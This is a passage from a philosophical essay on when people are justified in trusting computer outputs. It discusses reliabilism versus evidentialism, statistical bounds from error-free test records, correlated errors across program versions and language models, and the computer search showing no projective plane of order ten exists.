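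They discuss the agreement further in terms of robustness analysis, a method they take from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. Researchers build several different models, check whether they all give the same result, and look for a shared structure that could be producing it. Ajelli and colleagues found that their two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. But the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in GLEaM, and they traced this difference to its assumption of even mixing. This gives some reason to think that the timing of the peak, unlike the size of the epidemic, does not depend on how finely a model represents people's contacts.

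Durán and Formanek conclude that the core structures of the two models correspond very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. Comparing the models cannot by itself support so strong a conclusion, because both simulations started from the same initial conditions. If those were wrong, both could have put the peak in the wrong month. Weisberg's method calls for a wide variety of models because models that share an assumption also share any error in it.

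A history of successes and failures usually belongs to a technique, and it can serve as evidence about a new model that uses the technique. The agent-based model, for example, estimates how many people commute between towns with a gravity model, a formula from transport planning in which traffic rises with the size of the towns and falls with the distance between them. The formula's record in transport is a good reason to trust the commuting figures, but a weaker reason to trust the simulated epidemic. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in a quite different one.

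Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as a rather weak source of evidence for reliability, because it can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a model's assumptions and say what range of results would be credible. Ajelli and colleagues describe the mismatch between their simulations as expected, given what GLEaM leaves out. A difference of the expected kind is some evidence that neither program is badly wrong, but it is much weaker evidence if the modellers adjusted the programs until they got what they expected. Durán and Formanek think climate science has to rely more on expert judgement than on validation, because data are scarce.

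### From simulations to machine learning

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the reliabilist view to algorithms in general, including trained neural networks, and contrasts it with the idea that transparency justifies belief in their outputs. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reason to accept that account. A program called LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. If a network predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and a lack of fatigue counted against it.

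Durán holds instead that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. He regards this reliability as a propensity rather than a track record, so it depends on what the algorithm would usually do over a suitable range of cases, including cases it has never been run on.

The words "only if" are new, and taken literally they are too strong. The language model behind the 512-point cap set produced many failed attempts, so it was hardly reliable, but mathematicians who inspected the 512 points were surely justified in believing that the points formed a cap set. The definition works better if it covers only beliefs that rest on the output alone.

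Durán replaces the four sources with three broader types of *reliability indicator*. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, validation and the lessons of past failures, such as those of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The second, scientific practice, includes the expertise and established knowledge that people build into a system. The third is social and includes the debates and further experiments through which a community accepts or rejects a system's outputs.

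One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. In 2020, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would point to its *knowledge graph*, a map of relations between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that the drug inhibits a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells. Durán gives more weight to the biology that went into the system and to what happened after the announcement, when other doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes and the researchers accepted limits on when the recommendation held.

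Durán's main example of a failure is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, and they concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán answers that criminality is a social category and that nobody had connected the network with any theory of crime. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and judges the network unreliable.

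He is right to distrust the network, but his definition does not obviously support that verdict. He treats the score as 95 per cent accuracy, and a network that sorted 95 per cent of faces correctly would produce true outputs most of the time, whatever criminologists thought of it. (Strictly, the score means that if someone picks one photo at random from each group, the network rates the criminal's face as the more criminal about 95 per cent of the time.) A reliabilist has a stronger objection: the success may not carry over to other people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 100 is a criminal and the network is right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about 84 per cent of the people it flagged would not be criminals.

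### Rare and serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks because they can make "statistically insignificant but serious" errors. Such an error is too rare to change a system's success rate but so bad that people should stop regarding the system as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies to Humphreys and illustrates these errors with two examples. In the first, a face-recognition program that has always picked out the right suspect identifies an innocent person. The second is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to convert a number that was too large to fit in a 16-bit integer. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

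Durán finds the challenge compelling. He concedes that the quality of outputs may matter as well as the proportion that are correct, and he expects that his remedies will not cover every case. He adds that every theory of trust in algorithms faces this problem. That seems right, since an evidentialist also has to decide how heavily to weigh one terrible error against a thousand successes.

He attributes serious errors to indicators of reliability that are inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes four conditions for dealing with them. Researchers should run the program again under similar circumstances, because an error that recurs is probably systematic, while one that doesn't may be bad luck. When circumstances change, as they did for face recognition when people began wearing masks, researchers should suspend their trust until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the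 program. If they learn of a better indicator that would undermine their belief in an output, they have to adopt that indicator.

The remaining condition lets the wider community overrule the technical evidence. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for drug misuse, flagged one woman as a drug user because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Testing the program's code would have revealed this problem only if the tester had thought about pets, but a doctor who reviewed her history could have found the explanation.

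Rerunning the program helps to identify hardware faults, but it is a poor test of language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts will probably give a harmless one on the next run, even though it is just as likely as before to give the dangerous one. The conditions about changing circumstances and better indicators closely resemble Goldman's two qualifications, so they apply reliabilism more than they add to it. Only the appeal to the community clearly goes beyond Goldman, and Durán calls it a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge.

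An error can affect what people are justified in believing if it is evidence that the system was never doing what they supposed. If an error is serious only because it does great harm, that is a reason to check before acting, but not obviously a reason to change one's beliefs. Durán recalls a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. One husky labelled as a wolf hardly changes the success rate, but once researchers notice that the classifier relies on snow, they have good reason to expect many more errors on pictures of huskies in winter. This seems the best way to understand Humphreys's point, and a reliabilist who cares about propensities can accept it.

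### Being right without a reason

BonJour's clairvoyant, who is reliably right about where the President is but has no reason to trust himself, is a problem for any theory that makes reliability sufficient for justification. In 1990 Keith Lehrer described a similar case, in which a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from and never looks at a thermometer. Lehrer held that Truetemp does not know what the temperature is, because he has no idea that his thoughts about it are correct.

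The woman who believed the green lamp on her unlabelled box is in much the same position, except that her device is on the table. On the simplest reliabilist view, her belief is justified because the box happens to contain a flawless calculator. Anyone who finds that hard to accept should be equally unwilling to say that someone may believe an untested neural network's output merely because the network is accurate.

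Goldman replied to BonJour in 1986 that the clairvoyant ought to have reasoned about his own situation. If he had such a power, he would surely have come across some evidence of it, and since he hasn't, he should doubt that he has it. His belief is unjustified because he failed to use a good process available to him. The same reply works for the woman with the box, who knew that lamps can mean anything and would have suspended judgement after a moment's thought.

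This gets the cases right, but it brings reliabilism much closer to evidentialism. Nearly every adult knows that some programs work and others don't. If that knowledge defeats an adult's trust whenever she has no evidence about a particular program, she needs evidence after all. The two theories then differ mainly about small children and others who lack this general knowledge.

Durán and Formanek's demand for reasons doesn't resolve the Truetemp case, because it applies only to researchers who make claims about how to test a simulation. A reliabilist can also accept that Truetemp's belief is justified. Someone who knew about the implant would do well to ask him the temperature, but that person would have a reason to trust his answer that Truetemp himself lacks.

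Burge also requires reliability, but he thinks warrant takes a normally functioning competence as well. An accurate device that a stranger has put in someone's head does not obviously count as such a competence. Burge can therefore deny that Truetemp is warranted, as he can with the woman and her box, without requiring either of them to have evidence. But he has to say which competences count, and normal functioning is much harder to define for a neural network than for an eye.

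### One answer, several processes

A success rate belongs to a type of process, but every belief comes from a particular event that is an instance of many types at once. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and it later became known as the *generality problem*.

Suppose a committee writes a problem for a student competition but drops it because no one on the committee can solve it. No other mathematician can solve it either. Someone gives it to a language model, which outputs the answer 17 without a proof. Suppose also that the model correctly answers 90 per cent of all the mathematical questions people ask it, 96 per cent of competition problems, and 20 per cent of open problems. The process that produced the answer can be described as this model answering a mathematical question, a competition problem, or an open problem. If reliability requires a success rate of at least 80 per cent,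 belief in the answer is justified under the first two descriptions and unjustified under the third.

Always choosing the narrowest type doesn't help, because that type contains only this model's answer to this problem on this occasion. Its success rate is 100 per cent if the answer is right and 0 per cent if it is wrong, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified. Very broad types are no better, because a careless guess and a careful calculation get the same rating whenever the same system produced both.

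Goldman suggested in 1986 that the relevant type is the narrowest one that makes a causal difference to how the belief came about. In the example, the relevant type depends on whether the model treats the problem like other competition problems or works differently on unsolved ones. Nobody can tell which by looking at the network's weights. If the relevant type depends on what happens inside the model, opacity is again an obstacle to knowing whether a belief is justified, though reliabilism seemed to make opacity harmless.

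Durán's preference for propensities doesn't avoid the difficulty, since someone still has to say which range of cases is suitable. He quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that reliabilists need a method for determining the range over which to measure reliability. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán illustrates how much the range matters with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, although journalists have disputed many of the claims made for it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. This is sensible in practice, but it leaves open how narrow the range should be. A hospital in Seoul could still be too broad a category for a rare cancer.

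An evidentialist has an easier answer. If the person who asked the question knows that the problem is open, her evidence includes that fact, and she should go by the 20 per cent figure. If she thinks it is an ordinary competition problem, her evidence supports the 96 per cent figure, and she is justified though unlucky. A reliabilist can give the same answer by defining the process type in terms of what the believer knows, for example as trusting this model on a problem one knows to be open. But then justification depends partly on the believer's evidence.

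The problem also affects the two mathematicians with identical printouts. If the process is trusting one's particular machine, only the mathematician with the sound machine is justified. If it is trusting well-tested computers in general, both are. Without a rule for choosing between these types, reliabilism does not settle whether the mathematician with the faulty machine is justified.

### The person using the system

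Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that Durán and Formanek chose the wrong process. Goldman's principle is about processes that form beliefs, and a simulation doesn't form anyone's beliefs. A person forms a belief by interpreting the output, so the reliability that matters is that of the whole process, including the person.

Their example is a rescue robot from a German research project called KIARA, which helps police and other emergency workers investigate dangers such as dirty bombs. Suppose the robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows how the software works will be more cautious. The robot also draws a map of radiation, but its designers built the map for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this might walk into a laboratory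 full of contaminated air because the map looked clear. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the success rate required for reliability rises with the moral stakes, so a medical system has to be right more often than one that recommends films. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect justification in this way. Another view is that two people with the same robot are equally justified in believing that there is a door, but the one with more to lose should check before acting on that belief. This view still lets the stakes affect how people should act, and it avoids the odd result that a patient could lose her justification for believing a diagnosis only because the disease turned out to be more dangerous than she had thought.

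Their point about the user is harder to reject, and Durán has moved towards it. The published version of his chapter, *Beyond Transparency* (2026), refers to reliable "algorithmic systems", which include the social and technical setting as well as the program. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) goes further and treats a person and an AI system working together as a single process. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and the system form a reliable team.

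Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies which found that, on average, teams of a person and a system did no better than whichever of the two performed better alone, and did worse on prediction tasks. Adding a person to check an accurate system can therefore make the process less reliable, for instance if she overrules the system when it is right.

### Evidence in practice

The four sources help someone decide what to believe only if she knows about them. A researcher has to learn that a program passed its tests, judge how demanding the tests were, and weigh a good record against a worrying assumption. Feldman and Conee would say that she has evidence and fits her belief to it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call computational reliabilism a hybrid, because it requires both that the process be reliable and that responsible people have reasons to think it is.

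Durán's language obscures how the two parts fit together. He often writes that indicators "confer" reliability on an algorithm. Testing can do this when it leads programmers to find and repair a bug, but a favourable report on a program that nobody then changes doesn't make it more accurate. Ferrario and colleagues are clearer about one indicator, whether a person and an AI system working together outperform each of them working alone. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive". If the AI system never made a mistake, no team could outperform it, but a doctor who always followed its advice would still be part of a reliable process.

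If the other indicators are also evidence, the theory is consistent. Reliability makes a belief justified, and the indicators give people reason to think that the process is reliable. This reading also helps with one of three challenges raised in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024), which is to explain how warrant passes from the properties used to credit a system with reliability to beliefs about its results. On this reading, warrant doesn't have to pass from the indicators to the result, because the indicators support a separate belief about the system.

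Alvarado also doubts that anyone can assess a machine's reliability without considering its internal features, and the critics seem to be right about this. Durán's indicators of scientific practice include whether programmers have properly implemented a concept such as "health", which nobody can establish without knowing something about the program. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users should rely on independent certifiers, who need a description of the system's main components, its design choices and the problems its developers foresee. Certifiers need to know far less than every step of the process, but more than an outsider can learn from the outputs.

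Reliabilists and evidentialists still disagree about cases where a person's evidence about a system does not match its actual reliability. If a hospital falsely assures patients that experts have approved a diagnostic network, the patients are justified in trusting it on the evidentialist view, but on the simplest reliabilist view they are justified only if the network happens to be reliable. Reliabilism has the advantage of explaining what is wrong with the patients' position even though they have done nothing unreasonable. But the patients could not use this difference, because someone who has to decide now whether to believe a system's output cannot consult its reliability directly and has to go by what she knows about it.

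## What a record of past success can and cannot show

Someone deciding whether to believe a system's output will usually ask how often it has been right before. But a system can be reliable without a record of success, and it can have an excellent record by luck. The theories of warrant disagree most sharply about these two cases.

Suppose two clinics each install a program that judges whether moles are cancerous. The first clinic's program is right 99 per cent of the time, but it arrived this morning and nobody there has seen any test of it. The second clinic's program is right only 60 per cent of the time, but when the doctors checked its first ten verdicts against biopsies, all ten were correct. The chance of this was about 1 in 165, so if a thousand clinics ran the same trial, about six would see a perfect result.

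For evidentialists, the doctors at the second clinic have some justification for believing the next verdict, because they have evidence of past success and no sign that it was luck, while the doctors at the first clinic should suspend judgement. On the simplest form of reliabilism, the doctors at the first clinic are justified in believing a program they know nothing about, and those at the second are not, whatever the biopsies showed. Burge's default right, if it extends to such programs at all, covers the doctors at both clinics until someone has a reason for doubt, though only the first program could give its users knowledge. Durán and Formanek agree with the simple reliabilist about which doctors are justified, but they also count a history of success as a reason to think a system reliable. On their view, the doctors at the second clinic have a real but misleading reason to think their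 program reliable.

On all these views, a record is evidence about reliability, so it matters how strong that evidence is. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people can calculate any measure of accuracy only once they have the right answers, and that anyone who had the right answer when making a decision wouldn't need the system. Relying on a record therefore always means using checked cases to draw a conclusion about an unchecked one.

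### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a process gives a wrong answer with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. It is about 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. After the second clinic's ten biopsies it is 26 per cent. The program's true error rate of 40 per cent is above that bound, which the method allows to happen by chance in up to 5 trials out of 100. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who finds one mistake in 300 answers can exclude only error rates above about 1.6 per cent.

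The chance that a program's error rate is below 1 per cent depends partly on how common good programs were to begin with, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95 per cent. Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs for testing, of which 100 never make a mistake and 900 err 1 per cent of the time. All 100 good programs pass 300 checks, but so do about 44 of the others. Nearly a third of the programs with clean records therefore have an error rate of 1 per cent.

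An error rate of 1 per cent may be low enough to trust a single answer, but it is too high for a long argument in which every step has to be right. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance that the whole chain is right, the error rate per step must be no more than about 1 in 19,500, and a tester would need some 58,000 checks without an error to bring the upper bound down that far. A wrong step doesn't always ruin the conclusion. The four colour theorem survived the error that Schmidt found in Appel and Haken's proof, but mathematicians had to study the error to learn that it did.

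### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester checks a program on 300 photographs that show only 30 different moles, and the program treats pictures of the same mole alike, she has effectively run only 30 trials. The upper bound is then 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Trusting a system because of its past record assumes that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. Often they don't, because the cases people can check tend to be easier. Suppose a system gets 1 in 1,000 routine questions wrong and 1 in 5 hard ones. A tester who checks 300 routine answers has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, and she may then report an error rate below 1 per cent to people who bought the system for the hard questions. Choosing cases at random would solve this problem if she could check whichever cases came up, but she can't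 do that when nobody can check the hard answers.

Deciding which cases are similar enough to count is the generality problem again. A record can be even more misleading if the system can detect which of its outputs people will check.

### Systems that change after earning their record

The third assumption is that the process has stayed the same. Developers routinely update machine learning systems that are already in use. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine how these updates affect users who have spent months learning when to trust a system. They take the term from Hatherley's earlier work, where it refers to cases in which experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

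An update can let more mistakes through even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose a program misreads 50 scans in every 1,000, all of them from an old scanner, and a radiologist has learned to reread everything from that scanner. An update cuts the mistakes to 30, but they now come from a newer scanner. The radiologist still rereads only the old scanner's images, so 30 mistakes get past her where none did before.

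Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about updates, so that users hear about a change when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. Users would have too much to read if developers announced every change. Developers should still update, because a system that stays the same while its surroundings change becomes less accurate. Today's cases may no longer resemble the ones people checked. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but Ferrario and Hatherley note that many smaller changes need no assessment and can still alter how users ought to treat the output.

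Their definition concerns whether anyone can say why an output changed, but the relevance of a past record depends more on how many outputs changed, which people can measure without an explanation. If the old and new versions disagree on 1 per cent of cases, the new version's error rate can be at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. A hospital can estimate that disagreement by running both versions on scans whose correct reading nobody knows. If the disagreement is that small, the old record is still some evidence about the new version, though the radiologist would also need to know which scans the two versions disagree about. An update that changed half the outputs would leave the new version with almost no record, even if every change were perfectly explained.

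### Failure rates too low to test

Even if all three assumptions hold, some claims about reliability need more testing than anyone could do. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the kind of requirement set for systems that control aircraft. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. By the formula for clean records, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times that long, with no failures during the test.

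Engineers can also estimate reliability by extrapolation, but this can still require impractically long testing. They test a program until it fails, repair the fault, test again, and estimate from the trend how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli apply this method to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, but by then faults would appear so rarely that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

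The figures depend heavily on how often the software has to be right. Butler and Finelli assume ten inputs a second, which is typical of flight controls. If a system received one input a month and engineers could run each test in a tenth of a second, they would see a failure after 16 days of testing on average. A computation that mathematicians run once to settle one question can be far less reliable than flight software, so a person may reasonably believe a single output of a system that is too unreliable to fly a plane.

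Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts this will always be practical.

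This limit applies to testing, but not to every kind of evidence. If a program is short enough, someone may be able to prove that it meets its specification without running a billion trials. People can rarely do this for a trained neural network, so they depend much more on its record and should be very suspicious of a claim that it makes one mistake in a billion.

### A gauge that checks itself

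To build a record, people need a way to find out which answers were right. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who skips this step. Her petrol gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and since she can also see the reading, she concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else.

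Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Vogel used it as an objection to reliabilism, which seems to allow every step. If the gauge is reliable, Roxanne knows that the tank is full without knowing anything about the gauge, and the rest is simple deduction and generalisation. In 2002 Stewart Cohen raised the same problem for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. That includes Burge's view, at least for the sources it covers.

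If Roxanne did this every day for a year, she would have 365 apparent successes, and the formula would put the error rate below 1 per cent. But a clean record is evidence of reliability only if an inaccurate process would probably have failed at some point, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have passed her test every day.

William Alston discussed the more general problem in 1986 under the name *epistemic circularity*. An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular if a person has to rely on that source to accept the premises. Such an argument need not be logically circular, because its conclusion need not appear among its premises. Alston thought it could still justify its conclusion if the source was in fact reliable. But he recognised that a fortune-teller could defend her crystal ball in the same way, so this kind of argument cannot help anyone decide which sources to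 trust. He also thought people have no other kind of argument for the reliability of their most basic sources, such as perception.

One way to block Roxanne's reasoning is to hold that a source gives people no knowledge until they have independent grounds for thinking it reliable. Her first belief about the petrol would then not be knowledge. This requirement suits evidentialists, who already think she needs evidence about the gauge, but if it applies to every source, it leads to the regress that threatens their view. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that the requirement would leave people knowing nothing, and that they should therefore accept some bootstrapping to avoid scepticism.

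In 2009 Hilary Kornblith replied on behalf of reliabilism that a person who tests gauges by comparing them with their own readings will approve every gauge, good or bad. This way of forming beliefs about gauges is therefore unreliable, and the resulting beliefs are not justified under reliabilism. This seems the most useful reply for computed results, because it places the fault in the test and not in Roxanne's belief about the petrol. But if Roxanne knows that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", it would be strange if she couldn't conclude that the gauge is right today. Perhaps she can, but she shouldn't count it as a success in the gauge's record, because she had no way of recording a failure.

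People can make Roxanne's mistake without noticing it. A hospital might use a network's own diagnoses to label the scans on which it later tests the network, or a company might use a language model to grade the model's own answers and publish the score. Internal checks can still reveal some faults, such as a gauge that swings from full to empty while the car is parked. But a stuck gauge always gives the same reading, so people need a second source to detect its fault.

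### When two systems agree

The second source is often another computer system. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so how much their agreement should raise confidence in an answer depends on how often they are wrong together. The following table shows this for 10,000 questions.

| How the errors are related | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
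|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9,025 | 25 | 950 | 0.3% |
| One errs in half the cases where the other does | 9,250 | 250 | 500 | 2.6% |
| They err in exactly the same cases | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 5% |

If two systems are each wrong 1 time in 20 and their errors are independent, a result they agree on has about a 1 in 360 chance of being wrong. If half their errors are shared, agreement only cuts the chance of a mistake roughly in half. Systems that share more errors agree more often, but their agreement is less informative, so someone who merely counts agreements could easily be misled.

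Agreement between programs is stronger evidence that a result is correct when there are many possible answers. Two programs that produce the same ten-digit number are unlikely to have reached it through unrelated mistakes. They may still have made the same mistake, so people need to know whether the programs' errors have common causes.

Software engineers have studied this question since they began writing several versions of one program and letting the majority decide. They assumed that programmers working independently would make independent mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, reports a test of this assumption. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, which described how an anti-missile system should decide from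 radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

The versions were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. This is consistent with their earlier results, since a program can pass 200 tests without a failure and still have an error rate of about 1.5 per cent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two cases.

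The failures of some pairs of versions were far more closely related than average. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 too. The Irvine version failed on only 936 cases in total. If their errors had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed together.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult, not because they had copied from each other. Each program had to decide, for instance, whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers, possibly including some who made that mistake, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic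 but not with the limited precision they had to use. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had been fairly careful about their conclusions in the original paper, writing that their result might not extend to other programs and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. Their data support the second point. No more than eight versions ever failed together, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right in all one million tests. They also counted any wrong output as a failure, so two versions that failed on the same case did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

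Showing that errors are independent is much harder than showing that they are not. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose a shared fault makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overestimate the whole system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

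Language models have made it much cheaper to produce separate versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions written from the same specification. But 27 programs from one language model may be more like 27 attempts by one student than the work of 27 students. Using different models helps less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different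 companies. Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

These studies measured models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But the studies still give a clear reason not to treat agreement between two leading models as independent evidence, since both may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. Someone who wants to rely on their agreement should find out how often both have been wrong on the same questions, using questions like hers and checking the answers against another source.

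### A search that found nothing

Clement Lam and his colleagues published an unusually detailed estimate of how likely their own computation was to be wrong. The computation searched for a *projective plane of order ten*, an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line contains 11 points, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (Lam, Thiel and Swiercz, 1989) reported that no such plane exists.

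Earlier searches had ruled out certain configurations of points. If those searches were right, a plane of order ten would have to contain exactly 24,675 configurations of another kind, each made of 19 points. The researchers therefore looked for a plane containing one of these. Six of the plane's lines would each contain five of the 19 points, and there were 66 ways to arrange those lines. The researchers eliminated 21 of the arrangements by argument. For each of the other 45, a computer listed every way of adding the 37 lines that contain three of the points, and discarded reorderings of patterns already listed. This left 639,624 starting patterns. The computer then tried to extend each one to a complete plane, examining about 200 trillion possibilities in the main step. None came close to being completed.

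A broken search would also have found nothing. The researchers ran the hardest cases on a CRAY-1A supercomputer for an estimated 2,000 hours, and machines of that type reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam describes the result as a proof "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors". The researchers caught one error after a hardware failure, when they reran the 1,000 patterns processed just before the failure and found that the counts for the last pattern had changed.

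Lam and colleagues argued that such errors were nevertheless very unlikely to have hidden a plane. If a plane existed, any of its 24,675 configurations would be enough to build it. In the worst case, all of these would correspond to just one of roughly half a million starting patterns, so they put the chance of a random error affecting that pattern at about one in half a million. Other mathematicians had proved that such a plane would have no symmetries, so its configurations would probably correspond to several different patterns, and errors would have had to affect all of them to hide the plane.

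The estimate is a little optimistic, because it is based on one error when the researchers expected about two, and because the CRAY handled only 296,358 of the patterns. Two errors spread evenly over those patterns would give a chance of about 1 in 150,000. That is still very small, and the argument is good because the search had many separate chances to find the same plane, so one random mistake could not do much harm.

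But it covers only hardware errors. Lam and colleagues considered programming errors far more common, and they gave no probability for those. They had generated the 66 arrangements with two different programs and checked them by hand, compared a faster and a slower program on a few selected patterns, and calculated how many times the computer should generate each pattern. These checks revealed "no hint of any errors". They called their result experimental, kept a careful log, and hoped that someone would verify it independently.

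Dominique Roy did so in a 2011 master's thesis and also found no plane. His search used about 35,000 hours of computing time, according to *Nonexistence Certificates for Ovals in a Projective Plane of Order Ten* (2020). In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) then repeated the search in a different way, by translating the problem into formulas of logic and giving these to general-purpose programs. Those programs also produced records that other programs could check. They too found no plane, but their number of starting patterns differed from Lam's in 8 of the 45 cases.

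In seven of the eight cases, Lam's count was higher. Extra patterns would have wasted computing time, but they could not have made the search miss a plane. In the remaining case, Lam's search had 5,958 patterns where Bright and colleagues found 8,040, so it apparently never examined at least 2,082 possible starting points. The differences largely cancel out, leaving the totals for all 45 cases only 549 apart, so anyone comparing only the totals would have thought the two searches agreed to within a tenth of a per cent.

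Bright and colleagues could not find the cause of the discrepancies, because the code and data from the earlier searches no longer exist. Random hardware errors seem an unlikely explanation. All eight cases belong to the group that Lam's team searched on ordinary VAX computers, not on the CRAY, and in one of them Lam's count of 1,010 is exactly twice the later count of 505. That looks more like a systematic mistake in deciding which patterns were the same. Roy's total matched neither of the other two. *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) had already reported bugs that made previous searches for one of the other configurations miss some partial planes.

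Lam's conclusion has held up, and his estimate of the hardware risk may well have been about right. The problems came from a kind of error he could not quantify. When a paper reports a very small probability of error, it is worth checking which errors the figure covers, because the others may matter much more.

The three searches also show that the value of agreement depends on what people compare. Lam and Roy both reported that there was no plane, but two faulty searches could easily have agreed on that. The pattern counts were a much harder test, because two programs are unlikely to both find 111,538 patterns for the same case through unrelated mistakes. Lam's counts match the later ones in 37 cases, which is strong evidence that both programs handled those cases correctly. The counts differ in the other eight, which gave mathematicians a specific reason to doubt the original search.

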